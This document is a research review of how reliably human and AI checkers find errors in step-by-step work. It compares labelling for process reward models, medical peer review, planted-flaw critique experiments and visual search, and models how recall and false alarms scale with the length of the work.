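Pandit and colleagues, at Salesforce, labelled solutions to much harder problems. They took 80 recent problems from ten olympiads and similar contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and collected 200 solutions from three leading models of 2025. Annotators, most of whom had advanced graduate training, judged each of the 1,860 steps with the official solution available. Three rounds of human review followed.

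The annotators caught errors that a quick reader would miss. In one solution, the model presented an equation as general after proving it for only one value. In another, it left a case out of an argument by cases. People might expect only a reader of the whole argument to notice such an omission, but an annotator found this one while judging a single step.

The work took more than 500 hours including the reviews, which is at least two and a half hours per solution, or about 16 minutes per step. The BMJ reviewers spent just under two hours on an entire trial report. The olympiad labels may well be very accurate, but the time, the official solutions and the repeated reviews could explain that as well as the short steps could. The main text doesn't include how often reviewers overturned an annotator's label, so the accuracy of a single first reading is unknown.

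Ai and colleagues also had six annotators, who were given reference solutions, judge every step. They had some solutions labelled twice to measure agreement and sent back those with large discrepancies, but they report no rate of agreement in their account of quality control.

Hard2Verify includes one direct test of how the question put to a checker affects its answer, though the checkers were AI models. Pandit and colleagues asked each model to name the first wrong step, and separately asked it for a verdict on every step and took the first one it marked wrong. The average of Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones rose from 52% with the first method to 66% with the second, and GPT-5's rose from 71% to 77%. The solutions were the same, so the amount of text can't explain the gain. The researchers suspect that having to give a verdict on every step makes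 a model inspect each one more closely. Results for weaker models were mixed, and several did worse on a measure that penalises uneven performance. No comparable result for people is available.

### Checking the labels themselves

Experts could estimate how many errors PRM800K's labellers missed by relabelling a random sample without seeing the original labels, but no such audit appears to be public. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* did something similar to clean its data. It used a model to reassess steps from PRM800K, and removed those that people had marked as wrong but in which the model found no fault. It does not report how many such conflicts there were. A count would not have shown whether the model or the labellers were right, but it would have helped an auditor decide where to look.

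Most published audits check software-made labels against human judgment. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people inspected 450 step labels, apparently machine-made, from a system that writes software tests. They corrected 46, or about 10%. They could see the existing labels, which tends to make people agree with them.

*PRO-Step* (2026) concerns a system that searches for documents to answer questions. The researchers labelled 50 of the system's runs and agreed with the machine's step labels 84% of the time. They also had a second AI model relabel 500 samples using the same written criteria, and measured the two models' agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for steps that ran a search, and only 0.12 for steps of intermediate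 reasoning. The criterion for the reasoning steps was whether they contributed "new useful information", which the researchers call a subjective judgement.

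## Differences other than length

The *BMJ* reviewers and the PRM800K labellers did different jobs. Researchers scored the reviewers on the errors they reported and the labellers on their verdicts. Part of the gap between their results disappears when both are measured on the same scale.

### Converting the reviewers' score

Before any training, the reviewers reported 29% of the major errors. If a reviewer had a 0.29 chance of reporting each of the nine major errors, independently of the others, the chance of missing all nine would be 0.71⁹, or about 5%. The reviewer would therefore report at least one major error about 95% of the time.

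That is nearer to what first-error labelling asks, since the labeller has only one error to report in each solution.

The calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful. Differences in difficulty between errors hardly affect the result. If one error has a 60% chance of being reported and the other eight have about 25% each, the average is still 29% and the chance of reporting at least one is 96%. Differences between reviewers matter more, because a reviewer who is careless about one error is probably careless about the rest. If all reviewers had the same 0.29 chance of reporting every error, the number they reported would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, but the published figure for the first paper is 1.9. A beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of reporting an error vary between reviewers, can reproduce that spread. It implies that about 86% of reviewers report at least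 one major error.

The reviewers had nine chances to find an error, which helps explain why even 86% is much higher than 29%. With three major errors in the paper, the simple calculation gives 64%, and with one it gives 29%. A reviewer also gets credit for finding any of the nine errors, whereas a first-error labeller has to identify the earliest one.

So the two percentages measure different things. Reviewers are fairly good at noticing that a badly damaged paper has something wrong with it, but poor at finding any particular error. Process supervision requires finding the particular error, because a reward model learns from the verdict on each step. The conversion therefore explains why reviewers look so much worse than labellers, but it doesn't show that reviewers' recall is good enough for labelling.

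### Planted flaws in short AI outputs

A better comparison would plant flaws in short pieces of AI output and count how many of those flaws paid raters find. OpenAI has run two similar experiments.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used summaries of up to a paragraph, each covering one aspect of a longer passage. A labeller wrote a summary with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect, and wrote the criticism that would expose it. Other labellers, who had not seen the passage before, then wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could think of. The first labeller checked whether any of these criticisms covered the planted flaw.

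Working alone, the labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time (standard error 5 percentage points), almost the same as the *BMJ* reviewers' 29%, though the labellers were judging a paragraph and usually had only one planted flaw to find. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, but they averaged 0.62 valid criticisms per misleading summary.

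Some of this is due to the design, because the flaws were meant to be hard to spot. The near-match with the *BMJ* figure is therefore partly a coincidence. And although the summaries were only three sentences long, the passages behind them ran to between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 English words. In one of the paper's examples, a model summarises a story about a quiet king as set in "a medieval kingdom". The story is really about the video game Minecraft, but a labeller can't know that from the summary alone and has to find the evidence in the passage.

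McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, avoided most of that problem by using computer code. The answers in their training data averaged between 313 and 396 tokens, about a screen of Python. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Other contractors reviewed the altered code. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and the median review took about 50 minutes.

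The reviewers still caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either of the two AI models that McAleese and colleagues tested. (The paper gives the human rate only in a chart.) The bugs were harder than usual because contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. But this rule selected bugs that were hard for models, so it should have lowered the models' scores at least as much as the reviewers'.

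McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to see why people had done worse. They give three main reasons, none of which is the length of the code. In order of importance, the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot. The first is the same problem that makes the *BMJ* figure hard to interpret, since a contractor who writes a brief review may have noticed more than they wrote down.

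McAleese and colleagues also studied errors that nobody had planted. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When an AI critic claimed to find a problem, they showed its critique to a second rater, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The two samples differ, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Even so, first raters seem to have missed many flaws that second raters accepted as serious once the critic pointed them out.

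Both experiments used models that are now outdated, so their results for AI critics provide little evidence about current systems. Human raters today might do better or worse than these contractors did, because although people have not become slower readers since 2022, the work they judge has changed. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) warned that mistakes become subtler as models improve.

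The experiments show that a short unit is not enough to produce high recall. Shortness may still help, but neither team planted the same flaw in a longer piece of work to see whether people missed it more often.

### A verdict on every item

If checkers notice errors that they leave out of brief reviews, they should report more errors when they have to answer a question about every item. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) gives the most useful evidence on this from peer review, because it compares two ways of checking the same manuscripts.

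A research team took 119 reports of randomised trials, as first submitted to medical journals, along with the reviews the journals had received. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a manuscript of this kind. Each completed an online training module and judged one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer.

COBPeer covers nine topics. Eight come from CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should contain, and include how the researchers assigned patients to groups, how many patients dropped out, and what harms occurred. For each of these, the reader answers yes or no to bullet points about whether the manuscript gives the information. For the ninth, the reader compares the main outcome in the manuscript with the one in the trial's public register, to check whether the authors switched it. Two experienced reviewers of medical evidence had judged every manuscript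 on the same nine topics, and their judgments served as the answer key.

| | One early-career reader with COBPeer | All the journal's reviewers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged, out of 421 | 352 (84%) | 80 (19%) |
| Sound topics flagged, out of 650 | 241 (37%) | 131 (20%) |
| Precision | 59% | 38% |
| Topics judged correctly per manuscript, out of nine | 6.39 | 5.03 |

The novices reported more than four times as many of the problems as the journals' reviewers, who numbered 2.5 per manuscript on average. The novices also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, but their precision was higher, so they did not find more problems only by making more complaints.

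The journal reviewers flagged 19% of the topics that had a problem and 20% of those that did not, so their comments carried no information about whether the reporting was incomplete. Someone who called every topic sound without opening the manuscript would have scored 5.46 out of nine, which is higher than the reviewers' score. This makes sense if the reviewers weren't trying to judge whether the reporting was complete. A reviewer who writes about blinding may be objecting to how the trial was run, while the answer key is about whether the paper describes the blinding fully.

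The manuscripts were the same in both conditions, so their length cannot explain the difference. But requiring a verdict on every item was only one of several changes. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the novices also had training, a tool that spelled out what to look for, and only this one task, and that they knew they were taking part in research. The tool also made the unit of checking smaller. Someone checking whether a paper describes its method of random assignment can go straight to the methods section. The experiment can't separate the effect of having to answer from the effect of having less to read for each answer.

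The results suggest that how well forced verdicts work depends on the topic. On trial registration, where the reader looks for a registration number and similar details, the novices flagged 16 of the 18 problems and raised false alarms on 5 of 101 sound manuscripts. On harms, they flagged 69 of 71 problems, but also 44 of the 48 manuscripts whose reporting was sound, so the 97% recall is almost useless for telling good reports from bad ones. Readers with a strict list objected to nearly everything because one missing detail was enough to count a topic as incomplete.

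Switched outcomes are more like the planted errors in the *BMJ* trial, because the reader has to notice a mismatch between two places. The novices caught 22 of 36 and raised 19 false alarms, while the usual reviewers caught 4 and raised 2. Telling people to make the comparison helped them catch many more, even though they had to consult a second document.

Two randomised trials of checklists seem to contradict this. Bruce and colleagues found that giving reviewers a reporting checklist did not improve the final version of the manuscript. But the final version depends on what the authors did with the comments as well as on what the reviewers found. The reviewers in both trials were statisticians or specialists in statistical review, who may have checked many of the listed points anyway.

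Requiring a verdict also can't make up for a checker's lack of understanding. In a smaller experiment, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a programming contest problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The contractors had to choose one within 20 minutes, without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and they often chose wrongly on the hard ones.

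### Instructions to verify

A milder intervention tells the checker what to compare but leaves the report open-ended. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested this on two AI models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For example, one edit changed a reported 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one place and left the original figure in the results. He kept the contradicting evidence in each paper so that a careful reader could find the error.

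With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. They found 22.2% when also told to check numbers in the abstract against the tables, and descriptions of figures against the figures. Pixtral-Large's detection rate rose from 14% to 25% when it read both text and figures, and from 18% to 25% when it read only the text. Including the figures therefore lowered its detection rate under the ordinary request, but not with the added instruction.

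The text of each manuscript stayed the same, so length cannot explain this gain. Part of it came from the choice of instruction, which described two of the three kinds of error that Alharbi had planted. A checker in real use would rarely get such a good hint. Even with this instruction, the models missed 78% of the errors. Alharbi does not report the number of false positives, so some of the extra detections may have come from the models flagging more errors overall.

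In late 2025, OpenAI described a model that reviews code. Its developers could make it catch more real bugs, but also raise more false alarms, by changing its guidelines from reporting only the most certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

These experiments used AI models, and people may respond differently. The labellers in the summary experiment were told to be extremely thorough, and they found 27% of the planted flaws. Asking people to be careful may help less than asking them to compare two particular things, but none of these researchers tested that on people.

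### How often there is an error to find

Someone who has found an error in nearly every solution today will read the next one suspiciously, but probably wouldn't after reading a hundred sound ones in a row. Most experiments on this effect concern visual search, where people look for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a tumour in a breast scan.

According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first researchers in visual cognition to examine how detection depends on how often targets appear. They found that people become much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. If a checker misses 10% of errors when half the items contain one, a fourfold rise would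 mean missing 40% when errors are rare.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 scans that showed cancer and 50 that did not into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the scans over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during ordinary work than in that session. Because the scans were the same, neither their size nor their difficulty can explain the difference.

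When targets are rare, searchers seem to give up sooner and inspect less of the image before deciding that it is clear. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, most misses of rare targets come from such incomplete searches. Searchers also seem to become more reluctant to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes a fall in both correct detections and false alarms, which a higher threshold for reporting would produce.

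Baggage screeners and radiologists give a verdict on every bag or scan, so requiring a verdict on each small unit does not protect against the effect. A person can still say "clear" without looking properly.

Not every study finds that low prevalence increases misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy, since error rates were low throughout.

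If the effect carries over to reading, it would have helped people detect errors in both of the main records, because errors were plentiful in every *BMJ* paper and most of the solutions in PRM800K's second phase were visibly wrong. The labels OpenAI collected under those conditions may be better than those the same people would produce for a model that is right 99 times in 100. As models improve, labellers will see fewer errors, and the visual-search results suggest that they will then miss a larger share of them.

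That is an inference from pictures to text. The DeepMind ratings of grade-school solutions are consistent with it, since the errors two raters reported overlapped least for the model that made the fewest mistakes. But the overlap would fall even if the raters worked no differently, because when real errors are rare, a larger share of the reports are false alarms, and two raters seldom raise the same false alarm.

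The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only when they mixed in bursts of trials where targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right. This also raised false alarms. OpenAI's hidden quality-control problems resemble another remedy, catch trials, in which supervisors insert cases they know contain a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that catch trials gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

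### Having the right answer

PRM800K's labellers had the correct final answer, and the ProcessBench experts had full reference solutions. A journal reviewer has neither, since nobody yet knows the correct result of a new trial.

McAleese and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a reference helps, though their raters were judging reviews of code. When the raters had a description of the planted bug, they agreed fairly well on whether a review mentioned it, but less on whether a review was complete or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two reviews of ordinary faulty code was better, and agreed noticeably more when the code contained a planted bug and they had its description.

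McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons without planted bugs, and those critics performed far worse. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters made the reward model less accurate.

Two raters who read the same description will tend to agree even if it is wrong. But here the description came from the person who inserted the bug, so it was about as reliable as such a description can be.

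Pointing at a possible flaw is a weaker kind of help than supplying the answer. Saunders and colleagues showed some labellers eight criticisms written by a model, and these labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers who didn't see the criticisms. The share of the labellers' own criticisms that the person who planted the flaw considered valid barely changed, at 71% against 73%. So the help did not work mainly by persuading people of false claims. Labellers who had it still missed more than half of the planted flaws, in some cases perhaps because none of the eight criticisms mentioned the flaw.

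Suggestions can also do harm. OpenAI noted in 2024 that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about bugs that the critic had invented.

In everyday labelling, a labeller who can see that the final answer is wrong knows that the solution contains an error, so the prevalence of errors is effectively 100%. A correct final answer may make the labeller less careful, which would be a mistake on problems as hard as those in Omni-MATH.

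### Time, pay and expertise

McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent far longer on each line of code than the *BMJ* reviewers spent on each line of a trial report, but both groups missed many errors. The summary labellers, who also missed many, had no time limit but took only about 10 minutes, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

These groups did such different work that the comparison shows only that extra time per line does not guarantee high recall. The COBPeer readers had an unenforced 30-minute limit and reported far more of the problems on their list than reviewers who presumably took longer. How checkers spend their time may matter more than how much they have. Slower responses did not improve visual search, which is consistent with that.

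Pay is another difference, since journals usually don't pay reviewers and AI companies do pay labellers. But the contractors who missed the planted bugs were paid to review code, so payment is not sufficient either. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports an experiment in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others. Prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. If that holds for labelling, a bonus for each error found would help but not fully make up for errors being rare. It might also encourage false alarms.

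There is better evidence that expertise matters. Bruce and colleagues combined two randomised trials in which a Spanish medical journal added a statistical reviewer to some manuscripts. The final versions of those manuscripts were 0.58 standard deviations better than the others (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). This is a fairly large effect, but it comes from about a hundred manuscripts at one journal, and the trials measured the quality of the revised paper, which also depended on the authors' work. McAleese and colleagues ranked not knowing a library second among the reasons their contractors missed bugs.

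COBPeer's novices outperformed experienced reviewers, but they were answering questions that experts had already broken down into bullet points. They could check whether a paper stated how many patients had dropped out without knowing whether the number was a concern. Even after the training module's explanations, they averaged 60% on its exercises. A good set of questions can replace some expertise when the error is a missing detail, but probably much less when the checker has to see why an argument fails.

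The table sets out each difference, with what it does to the number of errors that checkers report.

| Difference | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for finding any error, instead of a share of all errors | Raises the *BMJ* reviewers' score from 29% to between 86% and 95% | Strong for the direction, since it is arithmetic; the size depends on how much reviewers differ |
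| Verdict on every item, instead of an open report | More errors reported, and more false alarms | Moderate: Chauvin and colleagues used the same manuscripts, but training and the tool changed too |
| Instructions on what to compare | More errors reported | Moderate for the two AI models that Alharbi tested; weak for people |
| Errors common instead of rare | Fewer misses, and more false alarms | Strong for images, despite one contrary result; an inference for text |
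| Reference answer or description of the flaw | More consistent verdicts, and probably fewer misses | Moderate: McAleese and colleagues measured agreement, and ProcessBench experts described their own difficulties |
| More time | Probably fewer misses, up to a point | Weak: the groups did different work, and slower responses did not help in visual search |
| Pay | Probably fewer misses | Weak: one experiment on rewards, in visual search |
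| Expertise | Fewer misses where the error takes specialist knowledge to see | Moderate: Bruce and colleagues combined two randomised trials, with an indirect outcome |

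## How accuracy per step adds up over a long work

The length of a work can change a checker's results even when nothing else about the task changes. Suppose a checker judges every step of a work. Its results depend on its recall per step *s*, its false-alarm rate per step *f*, and the number of steps *n*. The values of *s* and *f* below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Equal attention to every step

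If the checker reads step 150 as carefully as step 1, the chance of catching a particular error is *s*, however long the work is. A checker with 90% recall catches nine in ten errors in both an 8-step algebra solution and a 200-step proof. Length can lower recall only if it affects how well each step is checked, for example by leaving less time per step.

False alarms accumulate with length. A correct work passes only if the checker raises no false alarm on any of its *n* steps. If the false-alarm rate per step is *f*, the chance of passing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 0.02, a correct work has an 85% chance of passing if it has 8 steps and under 2% if it has 200. To pass 85% of correct 200-step works, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% per step, one twenty-fifth as high.

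Precision also falls as the work gets longer. In a 200-step work with one error, this checker usually reports the error but also raises about four false alarms, so fewer than 20% of its reports are correct. In an 8-step work, also with one error, about 87% are correct.

Missed errors add up over a long work. If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong and the checker misses 10% of errors, the probability that no error gets through in n steps is (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)ⁿ. This is 98% for 8 steps and 67% for 200, although the recall per step is the same.

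First-error labelling is an exception to the rule that recall stays at *s*, because a labeller who raises a false alarm stops there and misses any later error. If the only error is at step 101 and the chance of a false alarm at each earlier step is 2%, the labeller reaches the error with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. Multiplying by *s* gives about a 12% chance of marking it. For an error at step 5, that chance is 83%.

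### A fixed amount of time

Checkers seldom have unlimited time, so they usually spend less time per step on a longer work. Suppose each extra second spent on a wrong step has the same chance of revealing an error the checker hasn't yet noticed. Recall after *t* minutes on a step is then 1 − exp(−λ*t*), where λ measures how quickly the checker finds errors. If the checker divides a total time *T* equally among *n* steps, recall per step is 1 − exp(−λ*T*/*n*).

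If one minute per step gives 90% recall, λ is about 2.3 per minute. The table shows results for a checker with two hours in total.

| Steps | Chance that a correct work passes, with *f* = 0.02 | Time per step | Recall per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 15 minutes | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 36% | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 99.6% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 36 seconds | 75% |
| 800 | about 1 in 10 million | 9 seconds | 29% |

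At this value of λ, a paper would need about 800 separate steps for dilution alone to explain the *BMJ* reviewers' 29% detection rate in about two hours. That is one step for every five words in a 4,000-word paper.

The score would also fit a slower checker and fewer steps. If the paper contains 200 claims of about twenty words each, λ has to be about 0.57 per minute to give 29%. At that rate, a checker given a full minute for each claim would catch only 44% of errors. The same low score can therefore come from a long text or from claims that are hard to check, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

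The formula also implies that anyone with enough time will find every error, which is false for a reviewer who doesn't understand randomisation. Suppose the checker could recognise only 40% of the errors even with unlimited time. With the original λ, two hours on 200 steps would then give a recall of 30%, close to the reviewers' recall. Spending the same two hours on 8 steps would raise it only to 40%. On these assumptions, the checker misses 70% of the errors in the 200-step work, of which 10 percentage points are due to length and 60 to lack of knowledge.

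Dividing time unevenly among steps also lowers recall if errors are equally likely everywhere, because each extra minute on a step adds less to the chance of catching an error than the one before. A checker who spends two hours on 200 steps catches 75% of errors by giving each step 36 seconds, but only 63% by giving 100 steps a minute each and the other 100 steps 12 seconds each. An experienced reviewer may do better by reading unevenly, if the steps that get more time are more likely to be wrong.

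### Multiplying step scores

To choose between whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues score each one by the probability that every step is correct, which they compute by multiplying the step scores from their process reward model. If every step scores 0.98, an 8-step solution gets 0.85 and a 200-step solution gets 0.018.

Multiplying the step scores gives the exact probability that a whole solution is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, so the steps don't have to be independent. But the scores have to be accurate, because small biases compound. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large reward model was slightly biased towards positive labels. If a model gives 0.98 to steps that are right only 97% of the time, it overstates the chance that an 8-step solution is correct by a factor of 1.09, and a 200-step solution by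 a factor of nearly 8.

Lightman and colleagues note that multiplying step scores also creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps. For example, a 60-step solution in which every step scores 0.99 gets 0.55 overall, while a 5-step solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.6 gets 0.58. The shorter solution ranks higher despite its doubtful step.

An alternative is to score a solution by its weakest step. This would favour the long solution in this example, but it does not account for how small doubts add up. Sixty steps at 0.9 each would score 0.9, although the chance that they are all correct is about 0.2%.

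Lightman and colleagues tried both rules by choosing the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. They got a correct answer on 78.2% of the problems with multiplication and 77.6% with the weakest-step rule. When they counted neutral steps as wrong, they got 77.4% with multiplication and 77.8% with the weakest-step rule. With 500 test problems, these gaps are two or three problems. Attempts at the same competition problem may not differ enough in length for the rule to matter much, so the results are of little help in choosing between a 20-step solution and a 200-step one.

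For training smaller models, the same researchers used a cut-off instead. They counted a step as wrong if the large model gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, and a solution as correct if no step was wrong. A solution with 200 steps scored at 0.98 each would pass, even though the product of those scores is 0.018. A developer who uses a cut-off for long work needs to decide how much doubt to tolerate across the whole work as well as at each step.

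A third option is to add up the step scores. In *The Critical Horizon*, a theoretical paper on inspecting work that passes through many stages, Emadi (2026) objects that this rewards work that is only mostly right. With 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step solution has 99 correct steps on average, but only a 37% chance that all 100 are correct. In a test on 50 model-written solutions to grade-school problems, 16% had a wrong answer despite scoring at least 0.80 on the additive measure.

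At 95% accuracy per step over 100 steps, almost every attempt contains a mistake, so training a model directly on the product provides only about 0.6% of the training signal that the sum does. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the model improves.

### Shared mistakes, dependent steps and repairs

The formula for passing correct work treats false alarms on different steps as independent, and this assumption matters a lot for long works. Suppose one checker in ten faults 20% of sound steps and the other nine never raise a false alarm. The average rate is still 2%, but a correct 200-step work passes about 90% of the time, rather than the under 2% given by the formula, because nine checkers in ten never fault a sound step.

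Several checkers can also make the same mistake. Lightman and colleagues' reward model missed an error in a solution to a problem about Alice and Bob, who each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten. A second checker may find the count of five convincing for the same reason as the first.

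Emadi's analysis includes a formula for a similar problem, in which a model continues several times from the same starting point and the results resemble one another. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, then *W* results are equivalent to *W*/(1 + (*W* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten results are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and no number of results is equivalent to more than five. For a language model's continuations on grade-school problems, ρ was about 0.49, so even a large number of attempts was equivalent to little more than two independent ones.

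The formula applies to checkers only by analogy, because it describes how precisely an average of results estimates the chance of success. The correlation between human checkers' misses would have to be measured separately.

A later step can take longer to check when it depends on earlier ones, because the checker has to look back. In the time formula, λ is then lower towards the end of the work.

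Dependence between steps can also help a checker find errors, since one mistake may have several visible consequences. Suppose a checker has a 30% chance of noticing an error where it occurs, and a 10% chance of noticing something odd in each of the next five steps. If these chances are independent, the chance of noticing at least one sign of the error is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or 59%. A checker may therefore detect an early error more often in a longer work than in a short one. The checker still has to trace the oddity back to its source, or it will label the wrong step.

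Multiplying step scores works badly when later steps correct earlier errors. If a wrong line scores 0.05, the whole solution can't score above 0.05, even if the model later fixes the mistake. Gan and colleagues estimate both breaks and repairs, which suggests a better calculation. If each step has a 2% chance of breaking a sound argument and a 10% chance of repairing a broken one, the chance that the argument is sound levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. Without repairs, it would fall below 2% by step 200.

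### Training on final results alone

Developers would not need to check each step if verdicts on whole attempts taught a model just as well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, the number of attempts needed to learn from such verdicts grows only polynomially with length, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps.

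In this setting, each step has a hidden score, and the learner sees only the total for each attempt, so it looks for step scores that reproduce the recorded totals. Errors can cancel in some attempts, with one step scored too high and another too low. But many attempts pass through the same intermediate situation after different beginnings and before different endings. If the learner's scores for the beginnings are wrong by varying amounts, the errors won't cancel in every combination, and some of its totals won't match the recorded ones.

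Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many attempts are needed. For *H* steps and a permitted shortfall of ε from the best performance, total scores alone require on the order of *H*⁴/ε² attempts. The known minimum with step scores is on the order of *H*³/ε². For 200 steps, the difference is a factor of 200, leaving constants aside. But each attempt with step scores needs 200 scores instead of one, so the number of scores is about the same, and scoring each step would not clearly reduce the labelling work.

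These results depend on the recorded attempts covering the situations and actions that a good policy would use. Jia and colleagues point out that when a language model writes one token at a time, the current situation includes everything it has written so far. Covering each situation therefore means covering whole texts, which can require exponentially more data.

The second condition is that the total is a sum. In Ren and Xie's worst case, an attempt instead succeeds only if every step is right. Each step offers two choices, and only one sequence works, as with a combination lock. Almost every attempt fails, and a failure doesn't show which choices were wrong. Getting close to the best performance takes at least 64 attempts for 8 steps, and at least about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 200. With step labels, the learner could find the right choice at each step from a few examples.

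A model that already solves a fifth of its problems is far from this worst case, because its successes are very informative. The result shows that final verdicts can't always replace step labels, but not how often they fail in practice.

Final results can be uninformative even when a task is short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that collect new attempts as they go. They construct a two-step task in which a learner that sees only the total score needs more attempts than one that sees a score for each step, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the reward. They also prove that total scores are enough for efficient learning in a broad class of other tasks.

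### Where to place inspections

A developer can inspect the work at a few points instead of labelling every step or judging only the result. Emadi analyses where those points should be, in factories as well as in AI reasoning. The aim is to learn from many attempts whether a particular stage works properly when later stages make the evidence less clear.

Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair mistakes. An attempt always fails if the first step is wrong, but if that step is right and 100 steps remain, the attempt succeeds only 0.6% of the time. A developer who sees only final results would need hundreds of attempts to tell a correct first step from a wrong one.

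In Emadi's model, each stage preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between attempts in which an earlier stage worked and attempts in which it failed. After *k* stages, at most ηᵏ of the difference remains, so the number of attempts needed to detect a failure grows exponentially with the distance to the next inspection. In one of Emadi's examples, a semiconductor factory has 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. With η = 0.85, the final test can reveal problems only in about the last 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one earlier inspection. With η = 0.90, the limit is 72 stages, so the final test is enough.

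If every stage loses information at the same rate, even spacing is best, because the hardest stage to assess is the one furthest from its next inspection. With *m* inspections over *H* stages, the longest gap is at least *H*/(*m* + 1), rounded up. A 200-stage version of the factory would need at least four inspections, about 40 stages apart. In a simulation with 20 stages and three inspections, even spacing gave a worst-case error 40–47% lower than placing the inspections early, late or at random.

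If some stages lose information faster than others, the best plan is to place each inspection as far along as the number of attempts allows, then place the next one the same way from that point. This puts inspections closer together where information is lost quickly. Whether or not the rate of loss varies, the number of attempts needed grows faster than any fixed power of the work's length unless the number of inspections grows almost in proportion to that length.

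The analysis assumes that a summary of the work's current state is enough to predict what happens next. It also compares cases that differ at only one stage, with all later stages working the same way. Emadi argues that AI reasoning loses information this way because many different wordings express the same content, but the amount lost at each step would have to be measured for the specific task.

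Most importantly for human checkers, the main results treat an inspection as equally accurate whether it follows five stages or fifty. An extension allows for inspectors who make mistakes, but its spacing rule still treats a long stretch as no harder to judge than a short one. But a person who inspects a proof after 40 new steps has to read all 40. In the time formula, recall depends only on the time available per step, so two hours spread evenly over 200 steps gives 75% recall whether the checker reads them in one batch or in five.

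## Experiments that change the length of what is checked

The obvious way to measure the effect of length is to plant the same errors in a set of manuscripts, give some reviewers whole manuscripts and others one section at a time, and count the errors each group reports. Nobody appears to have published that experiment with human reviewers. The closest studies of people varied the level of detail at which participants judged a text, or the location of an error within it. Experiments on language models come closer to this design, because researchers can run a model on the same paper twice without any memory of the first run carrying over.

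### People judging summaries and code

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied how people judge whether a long machine-written summary is faithful to its source. Annotators either gave a whole summary one score or judged it in small units such as clauses, in which case the researchers averaged the verdicts. With the small units, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100.

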